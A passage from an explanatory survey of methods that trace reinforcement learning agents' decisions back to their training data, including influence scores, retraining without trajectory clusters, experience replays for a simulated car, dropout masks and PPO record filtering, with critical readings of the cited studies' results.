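Because the LDS uses only ranks, a method that overestimates every effect tenfold can still score 1. The LDS also differs from leave-one-out accuracy. In the log with three corridor slips, a random half of the data contains none of them about one time in eight, and a robot trained on that half uses the corridor. Perfect leave-one-out scores would be zero for all three slips, so they could not be used to predict this, but scores that divide the effect among the slips could. Since the subsets are random, a high LDS doesn't guarantee that a method will accurately predict the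 effect of deleting one biased batch.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) used a more targeted check on language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers removed every sentence containing a certain grammatical construction, such as the use of "himself", and trained a second model on the rest. Comparing the two models showed whether the first had learned the construction from the removed sentences. They then tested whether three influence-function methods gave those sentences high scores. On average the high-scoring samples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the construction. A high score is therefore a reason to examine a sample and perhaps retrain without it.

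### Which assumptions reinforcement learning breaks

Most of these methods were designed for a model that learns from a fixed dataset. Reinforcement learning can break four of their assumptions.

One assumption behind the TracIn formula is that the agent trains with plain gradient descent. Many agents instead train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step according to the recent size of the gradients. Adam's first step moves a parameter by almost exactly the learning rate, however large the gradient is. In the three-record example, θ would move to 0.1 instead of 0.025. Deleting the second or third record wouldn't change the direction of the step, so both would have a leave-one-out effect of about zero. Deleting the first would reverse the step, so that record's effect would be +0.1, twice its TracIn score. Garima and colleagues say that the formula has to change for such optimisers.

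Agents also rarely reach an optimum. PPO makes only a few passes over each batch, and training often stops when the computing budget runs out. This is a problem for influence functions in particular, because their derivation assumes that the gradient is zero at the trained parameters.

The objective also changes during training. In Q-learning, the target of each update changes as the network's other estimates change. In PPO, the advantages and the old action probabilities change with every round. The Hessian of one loss function therefore can't describe the whole of training.

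Finally, an online agent has no fixed dataset. Hu and colleagues point out that even TracIn, which follows the training steps, leaves out the effect of an update on the data the agent collects later. Liu and colleagues tested TracIn on two rounds of PPO, collecting new data after each removal. Its LDS was 0.138 on HalfCheetah and 0.055 on a four-legged robot, and the second score was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

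Unlike online reinforcement learning, offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed dataset, but the targets in offline Q-learning still change as the agent learns. Behavioural cloning has both a fixed dataset and a fixed loss, so of the methods that train a policy, it comes closest to the conditions these influence estimators assume.

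## Which recorded trajectories explain an agent's decision?

With a fixed dataset, an investigator can also retrain the agent without some of the data instead of estimating that data's influence. This is practical if she divides the data into a few large groups and removes one at a time, although choosing the groups is hard. Testing ten groups takes only ten extra training runs, and each run measures the real effect of removing a group, apart from the randomness of training.

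### Retraining without a cluster

*Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) groups trajectories by similarity. A neural network that processes sequences produces a vector for every observation, action and reward in a trajectory. The average of these vectors is the trajectory's *embedding*, a list of numbers that should be similar for similar trajectories. The X-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into clusters and determines how many clusters to use.

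Next, they train one agent on the full dataset and one more for each cluster, leaving out that cluster's trajectories. The algorithm, starting weights and settings stay the same. Let π be the policy trained on everything and π_j the policy trained without cluster *j*. To explain the action π(*s*), the method first finds the clusters whose removal changes the action most:

$$K(s) = \arg\max_j\ \mathrm{dist}\big(\pi(s),\,\pi_j(s)\big)$$

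If several clusters tie, it selects the one whose removal changes the dataset least:

$$c(s) = \arg\min_{k\in K(s)} W(d,\,d_k)$$

Here *d* summarises the full dataset and *d_k* the dataset without cluster *k*. To compute each summary, the method adds up the trajectory embeddings, divides the sum by a constant, and applies a softmax function, which turns the result into positive numbers that add up to 1. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one summary must shift to become the other. The user then sees the three trajectories in the selected cluster that best match the current situation.

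Suppose a delivery robot turns left at a junction, and its log has three clusters. When trained without cluster A, it still turns left, but without B or C it turns right. If the distance between two actions is 1 when they differ and 0 when they are the same, B and C tie. If removing B shifts the summary by 0.02 and removing C shifts it by 0.10, the method selects B because its shift is smaller.

The tie-break serves the stated aim of finding the smallest set of trajectories whose removal changes the decision. But if no removal changes the action, every cluster ties at zero and the rule still selects one. With continuous actions, such as motor torques, exact ties almost never happen, so cluster size rarely affects the selection.

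### Results in three environments

Deshmukh and colleagues tried the method on a small grid with goals and lava, on the Atari submarine game Seaquest, and on HalfCheetah. The value estimates in the table are the agents' predictions of their return from the start, not scores from play.

| | Grid-world | Seaquest | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 60 | 717, in 30-step pieces | 1,000, in 25-step pieces |
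| Clusters | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Value estimate, full data | 0.306 | 86.0 | 131.5 |
| Value estimate, one cluster removed | 0.286 to 0.306 | 3.0 to 89.2 | 83.6 to 138.8 |
| Actions that changed | 2% to 14% | 90% to 94% | (continuous) |

In one grid-world example, the agent moves right from a cell near a corner. One of the explanatory trajectories passes through that cell, and the others are further away. In Seaquest, the method explains a move to the left with recordings in which the submarine turns to face enemies coming from that side. For HalfCheetah, it matches a set of six torques with recordings of the robot getting up from the floor, and these recordings are much easier to understand than the torques.

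The quantitative results are less convincing than the examples. In the grid-world, three clusters received all the attributions, and half of the attributions went to the cluster whose removal changed the data summary least. The cluster labelled "falling into lava" received none, although removing it changed the action in 7 of the 49 cells.

In Seaquest, removing any cluster changed at least 90% of the actions. The game has 18 actions, so two policies that chose among them at random would differ 94% of the time. The retrained agents agreed with the original little more often than chance. Many of the 18 actions may be nearly interchangeable at a given moment, so small changes in training could change which one the agent picks. Without a comparison that removes random trajectories, these changes are only weak evidence that a cluster's content mattered.

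The attributions also depend on the measure of distance between actions. Removing the Seaquest cluster with the smallest data distance changed the action in 93% of states. If the action distance only recorded whether two actions differed, that cluster would have received the attribution in all of those states, but it received 31% of the attributions. Deshmukh and colleagues must have used a finer action distance, which they don't specify.

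They also claim that the agent trained on all the data always has a value estimate at least as high as those of the agents trained with a cluster removed. Their results contradict this, since removing any one of two Seaquest clusters or three HalfCheetah clusters raised the estimate. Those two Seaquest clusters together received 57% of the attributions, while a cluster whose removal cut the estimate from 86 to 3 received only 3%. This mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake, because an action can depend on data that barely affects the overall value. But the estimates are doubtful. The HalfCheetah agents used plain SAC, which greatly overestimated values in Kumar and colleagues' offline experiment.

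Deshmukh and colleagues then trained Seaquest agents with a different algorithm and concluded that similar clusters mattered. However, for all eight clusters, the published rates of changed actions for the two algorithms match to four decimal places. Separately trained agents would be very unlikely to produce identical rates, so this looks like a copying error.

Finally, they asked ten people who understood the grid-world to pick the trajectory that best explained an action. Two of the four options came from the method, and participants picked one of these 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When participants could pick every trajectory they thought relevant, about nine of the ten included one of the method's two trajectories, but the other often did no better than a random trajectory.

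This study measures whether people find the explanations plausible, not whether the trajectories caused the action. Deshmukh and colleagues treat agreement as a good sign and disagreement as people's failure to identify the real causes, so no result could have counted against the method.

### What held up in a replication

In a reproducibility study of *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tested four of the original paper's claims. They had the original code only for the grid-world, so they wrote the rest themselves. They also added tests on the Atari games Breakout and Q\*bert.

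| Claim | Grid-world | Seaquest | HalfCheetah | Breakout | Q\*bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a cluster lowers the value estimate | Held | Held | Failed | Held | Failed |
| Clusters match recognisable behaviours | Held | Failed | Failed | Unclear | Unclear |
| Distant trajectories affect decisions | Held | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| People recognise the responsible trajectories | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

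On HalfCheetah, seven of the ten agents trained without one cluster of trajectories had a higher value estimate than the agent trained on all the data. The Seaquest result only weakly supports the first claim, because a lack of computing power limited training to ten rounds of 100 steps. The full-data agent's estimate was 3.6, compared with 86 in the original paper. Only one of the three Seaquest behaviours, refilling oxygen, clearly matched a cluster.

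To test the claim about distant trajectories, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a larger grid and measured how far the selected trajectories were from the cell where the agent made its decision. Most of the average distances were over six steps. This confirms that the method selects distant trajectories, but doesn't show that each one matters. The method removes a whole cluster at once, so if only one of eight trajectories passes through the cell, that one may be responsible for the entire change. In the original example of moving right, retraining without the cluster left the agent rating all four directions equally, as one would expect if the cluster held the only useful experience of that cell.

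The replication of the human study had 20 participants, who picked one of the method's trajectories 72.5% of the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues thought this sample was still too small to support the claim.

In their results, the selection rule also wrongly attributes decisions to clusters whose removal changed no actions. In Seaquest, two such clusters received 17.5% and 15% of the attributions. In Breakout, one such cluster received all of them, although removing a different cluster changed every action. Unless the figures come from different sets of states, the published rule can't produce the Breakout result, so the code or the table may contain an error.

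Abdel Sadek and colleagues criticise the method for allowing only one cluster per explanation. The method never removes two clusters together, so if each contains enough evidence for the same action, it misses both. Leave-one-out misses the corridor slips for the same reason.

The clusters are another source of uncertainty. With 60 grid-world trajectories, all those in a cluster had the same length, so the encoder may have sorted them partly by length. This pattern disappeared with 250 trajectories. The clusters also varied between runs, and reproducing the original example could take several attempts. Over five random seeds, the most frequently selected grid-world cluster received 50% of the attributions on average, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points.

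The average share of grid-world actions that changed was 4% with one replacement encoder and 86% with another, a gap so large that one of the figures may be wrong. A different clustering algorithm found eight clusters instead of the original ten, but three of them received 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% of the attributions, exactly as in the original paper. The value estimates after removing them were also almost the same, which suggests that both algorithms found much the same groups.

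A stronger test would repeat the training with several seeds and also remove random groups of trajectories of the same size as the cluster. Suppose removing the cluster changes the action in nine runs out of ten. If removing a random group changes it in eight, the cluster has little to do with the decision. If removing a random group changes it in only one, the agent probably did depend on something in the cluster.

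### Shorter stretches of behaviour

A trajectory can contain several behaviours. Even a 30-step piece may begin with a submarine escaping and end with it refilling its oxygen. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, try to cut trajectories where the behaviour changes.

The network learns to predict later states from the states and actions before them. It replaces its internal description of each step with the nearest entry in a small codebook, which has 16 entries for a simple grid and 128 for Seaquest and HalfCheetah. A second algorithm groups these entries by how similar they are and how often one follows another. Each group counts as a behaviour, so a new segment starts whenever the recording moves from one group to another.

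This grouping produced twelve behaviours in the grid, including crossing lava and approaching a goal, and ten in each of the other environments. Three of the ten in Seaquest have the same label, "exploration variety". Rishav and colleagues chose the balance between sequence and similarity partly to get groups that people could interpret, so readable labels aren't independent evidence that the method works. Their printed formula may contain a mistake, because it links dissimilar entries more strongly, the opposite of what they intend.

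To explain an action, they train a behavioural cloning model on the segments of each behaviour. They then select the behaviour *k* whose model comes closest to the agent's action *a*. For continuous actions with *m* components, this is

$$k^* = \arg\min_k\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(a_i - \hat a_{k,i}\right)^2$$

where *â_k* is the action predicted by model *k*. They report high accuracy but give no figure for it, and they never retrain the agent without the selected behaviour. The method therefore finds data that *resembles* the action, which may not be the data that caused it.

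The difference matters because reinforcement learning agents also learn from bad outcomes. The delivery robot avoids the corridor because its log contains slips there. A model trained to copy the recordings of those slips would drive into the corridor, so its prediction would never match the decision to stay out. The method would instead select recordings of the robot taking another route, even if the robot stayed out because of the slips.

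### Agents with several objectives

Some agents have to balance objectives such as speed and energy use. The user gives each objective a weight, and different weights can lead to different behaviour. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) adapts the cluster method to find which behaviours produce a given balance.

They run a trained expert agent for 25 episodes at each weighting, cut the recordings into overlapping 20-step segments and cluster them. They then train a smaller agent on all the segments, and further agents with one cluster missing. If *R^i* is the full-data agent's return on objective *i* and *R_c^i* is the return without cluster *c*, the relative change is

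$$\Delta R^i = \frac{R^i - R^i_c}{R^i}$$

A positive value means the return fell when the cluster was missing. With two objectives weighted *w*₁ and *w*₂, the cluster's score is |*w*₁Δ*R*¹ − *w*₂Δ*R*²|, which is large when removing the cluster helps one objective and hurts the other. The published HalfCheetah scores leave out the weights.

The clearest result came from HalfCheetah with speed and energy saving weighted equally. Removing a cluster of recordings in which the robot took small, slow hops raised the return for speed by 34% and lowered the return for energy saving by 15%. Removing a cluster with long strides lowered the speed return by 29% and raised the energy-saving return by 11%. When speed had three times the weight of energy saving, no removal changed either return by more than 5%.

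The score can miss behaviours that help both objectives. In a task where a four-legged robot earns rewards for moving along two axes, removing a cluster of fast diagonal movement lowered the two returns by 14% and 13%. These changes nearly cancel in the score, which was only 0.004. Rajapakse and colleagues also report the combined size of the changes, which makes this cluster's effect visible.

Unlike Rishav and colleagues, they test their explanations by intervention, but on a substitute for the expert that can differ considerably from the expert itself. For a swimming robot with equal weights on the objectives, the substitute's return on the first objective was 23% below the expert's, a difference almost as large as the effect of removing some of the clusters. They also don't report how much the results vary across random seeds.

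More importantly, the removed segments come from the expert's behaviour after training. The experiment shows which behaviours a new agent needs to copy the expert's balance, but not which training data gave the expert those behaviours, so it can't trace a bad habit to a faulty simulator or log.

### Records that change an evaluation

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates a policy's value from data that a different policy collected. For example, a hospital would want to use records of past treatment to estimate how well a new treatment policy works before using it on patients. In *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020) look for single records on which such an estimate depends too heavily.

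Their main method resembles Q-learning, but it replaces the best action in the next state with the action that the evaluated policy would take. It estimates the value of an action by averaging over similar records. If *v* is the resulting estimate of the policy's value and *v*₋ⱼ is the estimate without record *j*, they flag the record when

$$\frac{|v_{-j} - v|}{|v|} > 0.05$$

For this kind of average, they derive a formula for the exact effect of each removal, including the effect on the estimates for earlier states, without repeating the whole calculation. Records with few similar neighbours tend to have more influence. For example, if two records have values of −1 and 0, deleting the −1 raises their average by 0.5. With nineteen zeros instead of one, deleting the −1 raises the average by only 0.05.

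The medical data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients. Gottesman and colleagues used data from 346 patients with dangerously low blood pressure to build a policy, and 6,863 records from another 346 such patients to evaluate it. Each state had 29 variables. Each of the 16 actions combined one of four dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of four dose levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward depended mainly on the next blood pressure reading. The policy recommended whatever doctors had most often done in the 50 most similar states.

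The method flagged six records, and an intensive-care specialist reviewed them with charts of what had happened before and after. In one, the patient's blood pressure had fallen sharply but the doctors gave no treatment. That record had a 29% influence on the estimate. The patient was alert and had normal urine output, so the specialist judged that the reading was probably a measurement error or a brief drop that didn't matter. In another flagged record, a patient suddenly got worse but treatment appeared only at the next time step, which the specialist attributed to a wrong timestamp.

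The researchers replaced the low reading with the patient's last normal one and moved the delayed treatments back by one step. When they repeated the analysis, it flagged neither record, meaning the estimate no longer depended heavily on them. This doesn't prove the estimate was now correct, since nobody knew the policy's true value.

Gottesman and colleagues compared the flags with the actual errors in a cancer simulator, where they could calculate the true value. A dataset with no flagged records gave an error below 1%. The error was 23% when the flagged patients had highly unusual responses and 8% when their responses were typical. A record can be influential and still be sound, so the method needs the specialist's judgement.

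Three other estimators applied to the same simulated data each gave a different set of five most influential trajectories. Influence here depends on the method used to estimate the policy's value as well as on the data. It doesn't explain the policy's actions, because the policy was already fixed and the flagged records came from patients whose data wasn't used to build it. Deleting all six records would change the hospital's estimate of how good the policy is, but none of the policy's recommendations. To explain a recommendation, one would have to find the 50 states that determined it among the records of the other 346 patients.

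## Can a decision be traced to a single experience?

Leaving out a cluster of trajectories can't show which of its steps mattered. To find a single responsible step, an investigator has to repeat the training many times, leaving out a different small part each time. This takes little computation if the agent keeps its estimates in a table, like the simulated car in D'BEAST. Irfan and colleagues replay the car's training log from the same initial table, without some of the updates. The result is exact because each update is simple arithmetic on numbers they have stored or already recomputed.

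### Removing the event or only its penalty

Irfan and colleagues look for explanations among the car's *bad experiences*, the recorded steps in which something unsafe or unwanted happened. If the car leaves the road, it loses 100 points and the episode ends. For smaller hazards, it loses 1 point and the drive continues. These hazards include letting a corner of the car cross into the oncoming lane and driving at 1.5 metres per second or faster within 4 metres of a pedestrian in the car's path.

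The researchers compute the table by replaying the updates in three ways. The first replay uses every update and reproduces the trained car exactly. The second omits all the bad experiences. The third keeps them but removes their 100-point penalties, so the car still leaves the road and the episode still ends.

The third replay matters because an event can lower an action's value even without a penalty. A car that leaves the road also loses the reward it could have earned on the rest of the route. If omitting a road departure changes a decision, the cause could be the 100-point penalty or the early end to the drive. A developer considering a change to the penalty needs to know which of the two caused the difference.

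The two changes had very different effects on some small standard problems. In FrozenLake, falling into a hole ends the episode with a reward of 0, so there is no penalty to remove and the third replay is identical to the first. Omitting the falls, however, lowered the success rate from 11.0% to 7.5%.

In CliffWalking, the trained agent's estimate for stepping off the cliff at the start was −109. When the researchers omitted the falls, the estimate stayed at its initial value of 0. This was higher than the estimates for the other moves, because every step costs a point, so the agent kept walking off the cliff until time ran out. When they kept the falls and removed only the penalties, the agent still moved away from the edge. Omitting every bad experience of an action therefore leaves the agent with the action's initial value in the table, rather than making it neutral about the action.

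### Driving without the bad experiences

The car drives in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Every 0.2 seconds, it chooses one of nine combinations of steering and pedals, based on seven features such as its speed, its position in the lane and the distance to an object. It earns a point for each metre of progress and 50 for reaching the goal, and loses 0.1 per decision. The full task is a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who may cross. The car learned in six stages, each starting from the previous stage's table, with some help from a rule-based teacher.

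The table below gives the number of test starts, out of 40, from which the car reached the goal. Each row changes only the bad experiences of that stage.

| Stage | Share of updates that were bad | All updates | Bad experiences omitted | Only penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 19% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 25% | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 20% | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 32% | 38 | 39 | 38 |
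| Pedestrian | 14% | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 22% | 33 | 0 | 0 |

On the full task, either change reduced the car's successes from 33 to none, mostly because the car left the road. In the straight, turn and parked-vehicle stages, neither change made a difference of more than two starts. Bad experiences were at least as common in those stages, but the car could evidently drive them without learning from those experiences.

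In the loop and pedestrian stages, removing only the penalties did much more damage than omitting the experiences. An omitted experience has no effect on the table. An experience kept without its penalty still rewards the car for making progress, even if the car crossed into the oncoming lane to do so. The replay can therefore teach the car to prefer the hazardous action. In one of the tests, the car trained with penalties stopped for the pedestrian, while the car trained without them hit the pedestrian.

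Irfan and colleagues warn that part of the effect may come from the number of updates they changed, since they never removed an equal number of ordinary ones for comparison. Their results suggest that this can't be the whole explanation, because changing 24,227 updates in the parked-vehicle stage had almost no effect, while changing 11,809 in the loop stage had a large one. But the loop may be easier to disrupt. They also trained each stage only once, so another training run could give different results.

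### One road departure

To find decisions worth explaining, the researchers looked at starts from which the trained car reached the goal and one of the altered cars failed. From the altered car's last ten decisions, which cover two seconds, they picked the last one where the trained car would have acted differently. This gave the 47 decisions mentioned earlier. For every decision, they found a small group of bad experiences that would change the trained car's choice, with a median group size of one. In 46 of the 47 cases, the trained car then chose the same action as the car that had failed.

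In one case, the trained car would have steered left and braked, while the car without bad experiences went straight with the throttle on and left the road. The search traced the difference to a single step in training episode 435, when the car had gone straight from the same state and left the road. That step lowered the value of "straight + throttle" from 41.65 to 32.53.

The margin is the value of "left + brake" minus the value of "straight + throttle". With every update included, the margin is 6.14, so the car brakes. Removing the road departure changes it to −1.49, and the car goes straight. Removing only the departure's penalty leaves a margin of 0.48, which is barely enough for the car to brake.

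The single experience therefore moved the margin by 7.63 points. The penalty accounts for 5.66 of them. The other 1.97 come from the ordinary reward and the end of the episode, which together gave the car less than it would normally get from a state worth about 40 points. Those 1.97 points were enough to decide the choice, although a developer who saw only the first two margins might have concluded that the car braked because of the 100-point penalty.

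The step size can be used to estimate how much other experience contributed to this decision. Suppose 41.65 and 32.53 are the values just before and just after the update. The target was about −100, roughly 141 points below 41.65, and the update moved the estimate 9.12 points, or about 6.5% of the way. In D'BEAST, the step size for the *n*th update of a table entry is *n*^−0.6, so this was roughly the 96th time the car had gone straight from that state. The earlier attempts had brought the value to 41.65, close enough to the alternative's value for one bad result to change which action ranked higher.

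The calculation is also a fixed-future counterfactual, because it keeps the rest of the log the same. If the car retrained without this road departure, it would probably go straight there again, leave the road in a later episode and learn much the same lesson. So although the experience is decisive in the log, the car may not have needed this particular one to learn that lesson.

### Do the explanations hold up?

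Most of the groups the search found make sense. In 29 of the 46 cases, the group consisted of earlier attempts at the rejected action in the same state, which had ended with the car off the road, touching its edge or in the oncoming lane. In another 15, the bad experiences happened in the state that the rejected action led to.

As a check, Irfan and colleagues removed the same number of other bad experiences, chosen at random from elsewhere in the log. This never changed the decision, but it is weak support because the result was almost inevitable in a table. Each update changes one entry, and the change reaches other entries only if later updates pass it back along a route the car has driven. Removing a scrape at one junction therefore cannot affect a decision at an unconnected one. In a neural network, every update can change every estimate, so the same test would be much more demanding.

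For a better comparison, the researchers removed ordinary experiences of the rejected action in the same state. They could do this for 26 decisions, and it changed the choice in six. So a decision can depend on ordinary experiences as well as bad ones.

Some of the decisions were also so close that almost any small change in the values would have altered them, which makes a group of one less impressive. In the full task, the median gap between the two best actions was 0.009 points, in a table where values can be around 40. Four of the 47 decisions were exact ties, which the car settled by taking the first action on its list. In five, the car had never tried the action it preferred.

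The last test checked whether the decisions affected the drive. The researchers let a failing car drive up to the decision and then handed control to the trained car. In nine valid attempts, the trained car reached the goal three times. In its six failures, it had taken over one to four steps, less than a second, before the car left the road. When the researchers used the trained car's table without the explaining experiences, it failed all nine times, in the same way as the original failing car.

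This is direct evidence that a few recorded steps can decide whether a drive succeeds, but it comes from three successes. The trained car also rarely gets into these situations by itself. Its own drive passed through the state in question in only 38 of the 140 comparisons behind the 47 decisions. The other 102 explain what it would do on another car's path.

### Switching off part of a neural network

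One could replay a neural network's training log too, but each replay would take about as much computation as the original updates. *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the replays by arranging the network so that each experience trains only part of it. The method adapts *turn-over dropout*, from *Efficient Estimation of Influence of a Training Instance* (2020). Ordinary dropout switches off a new random part of a network at every update. Turn-over dropout gives each training sample a fixed random part, called its mask, and switches off the rest whenever the network trains on that sample.

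To estimate an experience's influence, the investigator reverses its mask and runs only the part that never trained on it. Let θ be all the parameters and *w_i* the reversed mask of experience *i*. With *f* as the target function, the estimate is

$$\text{influence}(i) \approx f(\theta) - f(\theta, w_i)$$

One training run is enough for every experience, because the same network contains a different "untrained" part for each.

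Hiraoka and colleagues apply this to SAC agents with replay buffers. Masking individual parameters made the agents learn badly, so they built each policy and value network from 20 small networks and let the masks switch whole small networks on or off. Each mask uses about half of them. They found that one experience had a negligible effect on performance, so they gave each group of 5,000 consecutive experiences a shared mask. They therefore trace a much larger unit than the single road departure in D'BEAST.

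A small example shows where the method works and where it fails. Suppose the delivery robot estimates the time for a corridor by averaging four blocks, which all start at 10 minutes. It makes two 30-minute trips. The first trains blocks 1 and 2, and the second trains blocks 1 and 3. Each update moves the average of the two active blocks halfway to 30.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Average |
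|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After both trips | 27.5 | 20 | 17.5 | 10 | 18.75 |
| First trip's blocks switched off | off | off | 17.5 | 10 | 13.75 |
| Retrained without the first trip | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 |

The estimated influence of the first trip is 18.75 − 13.75 = 5 minutes, but the true effect is 18.75 − 15 = 3.75 minutes. Switching off block 1 also discards part of what the robot learned from the second trip. A block can also be affected by an experience it never trained on. Block 3 would have reached 20 without the first trip, but it stopped at 17.5 because block 1, already raised by the first trip, was active in the same update.

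Hiraoka and colleagues discuss the overlap as a limitation. Any two masks agree on about half of the blocks, the lowest expected overlap possible for random masks. They also prove that the reversed part of the network is free of the experience's influence, but they have to assume that other experiences have a negligible influence on the part that this experience trained. That assumption is hard to believe when 300 groups each train about half of the same 20 blocks. The later data also stay fixed, because the agent collected them using the whole network.

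### Checking the estimates

The experiments used four simulated robots: Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. For each group of experiences, Hiraoka and colleagues compared the part of the network that had trained on it with the part that hadn't. The trained part should fit the group's value targets better, and it did for over 90% of experiences with every robot. Its policy should also choose actions that it rates more highly. This was true for over 70% of experiences with Hopper, over 80% with Walker2d and Ant, and over 90% with Humanoid, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

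These figures show that the masks work roughly as intended, but they measure only the direction of an experience's effect on itself. They don't measure the size of that effect or show whether the robot would have walked differently without the group. To find that out, the researchers would have had to retrain some agents.

They estimate that retraining once for each group would have taken about 462 days for Humanoid, compared with roughly 39 hours for their method. That saving comes almost entirely from replacing 300 training runs with one. Retraining ten times, leaving out a different group each time, would have taken little more than two weeks on the same machine and given them results to check the method's estimates against.

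### Deleting harmful experiences

Hiraoka and colleagues then used the masks to repair agents that had learned badly. At intervals during training, they reversed each group's mask in turn, measured the return, and kept the best of these reduced policies if it beat the whole network. In the two worst of ten training runs, this raised the average return in Hopper from about 1,000 to over 3,000. Returns in Walker2d also improved. A similar procedure for the value networks reduced the error in their estimates for Humanoid from about 30 to about 20 on the scale the researchers used.

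Some of the groups that lowered the return contained stumbles and falls. The groups that made the value estimates worse tended to be old, which fits the primacy bias that Nikishin and colleagues described. Deletion also helped agents whose networks the researchers reset periodically, so the resets hadn't removed every harmful effect.

It's less clear that the deleted experiences caused the poor performance. By the end of training in Hopper, the researchers could choose among 125 reduced policies, each using about half of the network. When the whole network performs badly, one of those halves may well do better by chance. A fair comparison would try the same number of random halves that don't correspond to any group, but the researchers reported no such test. The search also took up to three million extra steps in the simulator, twice as many as the longest training run.

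In another experiment, the researchers planted bad data. They trained agents on eight control tasks and, halfway through, multiplied the rewards of 5,000 experiences by −100. The altered experiences strongly influenced the value updates in seven of the tasks, so an investigator looking for unusual records would probably have noticed them. But when judged by error in the value estimates, they appeared helpful and some of the experiences around them appeared harmful, so deleting the group with the worst score would have left the planted data in place. The researchers suspect that the altered rewards stopped the agent from learning properly from the other experiences.

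Irfan's car shows the opposite danger, which is deleting useful experiences because they look bad. Its crashes and scrapes taught it to stay on the road, and deleting them made it fail. Neither a low reward nor a harmful-looking score is enough reason to delete an experience.

The masks also have to be there from the start of training, so the method can't be used on an ordinary agent that has already misbehaved. Switching off half of the network often makes an agent learn less well, so an agent trained with masks may behave differently from an ordinary one. In principle, an investigator could measure an experience's influence on the probability of a single action instead of on the return, but Hiraoka and colleagues studied only overall performance and the errors in the value estimates.

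## What if the agent collects its own data?

A PPO agent discards its records after each round, but their effects last. Suppose one record raises the delivery robot's probability of turning left at the first junction from 50% to 52%. If the robot makes 1,000 trips in the next round, about 20 more of them will start with a left turn. Training on the records from those trips changes the policy again, which affects the data in the round after that. The full effect of the first record includes all of these later changes.

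Hu and colleagues point out that this circular dependence is hard to follow with gradients, because the agent chooses its actions by random draws, which can't be differentiated. They also warn that when a method ignores the effect on later data, its errors may compound exponentially over the rounds. They avoid the problem by explaining only one round at a time.

### One round at a time

In each round of PPO, the agent finishes collecting data before it updates its policy, so nothing in that round's buffer depends on the updates that follow. Hu and colleagues therefore use the records in the buffer to explain only how the policy changes from the start of the round to the end.

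Their unit is one record in the buffer. To explain a decision, they use the log-probability of action *a* in state *s* as the target function. To explain how well the agent learns, they need a target that reflects its return. The true expected return would be awkward, because it depends on situations that only the new policy will meet, and returns vary a lot from one trajectory to the next. They use a surrogate that they can calculate from the buffer:

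$$f_{\text{return}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat A_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$$

This rises when the policy gives more probability to actions with positive advantages and less to actions with negative ones. The score is an adapted version of TracIn:

$$I(z_i) = \sum_{j:\,z_i\ \mathrm{used}} \nabla f(\theta_j)\cdot \nabla L_i(\theta_j)$$

Here *L_i* is the record's part of the PPO objective and θ_j are the parameters at step *j*. PPO maximises this objective, so the formula has no minus sign, and a positive score means the record raised the target. The formula leaves out the learning rate, which doesn't affect the ranking if it is constant during the round.

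The three records from the earlier TracIn example pushed a policy's single parameter by +1.00, −0.50 and −0.25. At the start of the round, the gradient of the surrogate return is the average of these pushes, about +0.083. Multiplying each push by this average gives scores of +0.083, −0.042 and −0.021. A record therefore counts as harmful if it pushes the parameter in the opposite direction from the buffer's average push.

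This is reasonable if most of the advantages are roughly right, because the average is then more reliable than any single record. But if most of them share the same error, the average is wrong too. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) filter a language model's attempts by comparing each attempt's gradient with a separate reference, the gradient from a set of solutions that people preferred.

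### Records with the wrong advantage

Hu and colleagues looked at the most harmful records in two small navigation tasks. In FrozenLake, these records included moves away from the goal with positive advantages and moves towards it with negative advantages. In MiniGrid, where the agent sees only nearby squares, it drifted away from the goal and still received positive advantages.

To check this pattern in FrozenLake, they estimated each action's true advantage by averaging over many trajectories and compared it with the advantage used in training. In many of the harmful records, the training advantage had the wrong sign, often with a large error. The product of the two advantages, which is negative when their signs differ, tended to decrease from the most helpful records to the most harmful.

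One such record shows the delivery robot correctly turning left and then making a wrong turn. The record describes the building accurately, so an investigator checking the simulator would find nothing wrong with it.

Hu and colleagues also tried skipping the influence scores and simply deleting records whose advantage has the wrong sign. They used repeated visits in the buffer to estimate the true advantages. This worked about as well as their own filtering in FrozenLake, but in MiniGrid the agent did worse than with no filtering. MiniGrid has many more states, so the agent rarely visits the same one often enough for a good estimate.

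### How a car learned to slow down

The records that matter most for an action can change during training. Hu and colleagues studied a simulated car learning to slow down when close behind another vehicle in Highway, a driving task. In each round, they ranked the records by their influence on the log-probability of slowing down in one such situation.

At first, the most influential records showed the car either slowing down with a positive advantage or taking another action with a negative advantage. The situation hardly mattered, so a record of slowing down on an open road could help the car learn to slow down behind another vehicle. The same pattern remained in the second phase, but most of the top records came from situations where the car was close behind another. In the third phase, the policy had almost settled, most influence scores were close to zero, and the top records showed no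 clear grouping by situation.

They measured this grouping with a quantity called *roughness*. They divided each record's score by the largest score in the round, then squared the difference between the scores in each pair of records. They averaged these squares, giving more weight to pairs from more similar situations, so roughness is low when similar situations have similar scores. Roughness was high in the first phase, dropped sharply in the second and stayed low in the third. They found the same trend in Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part arm up to a target height.

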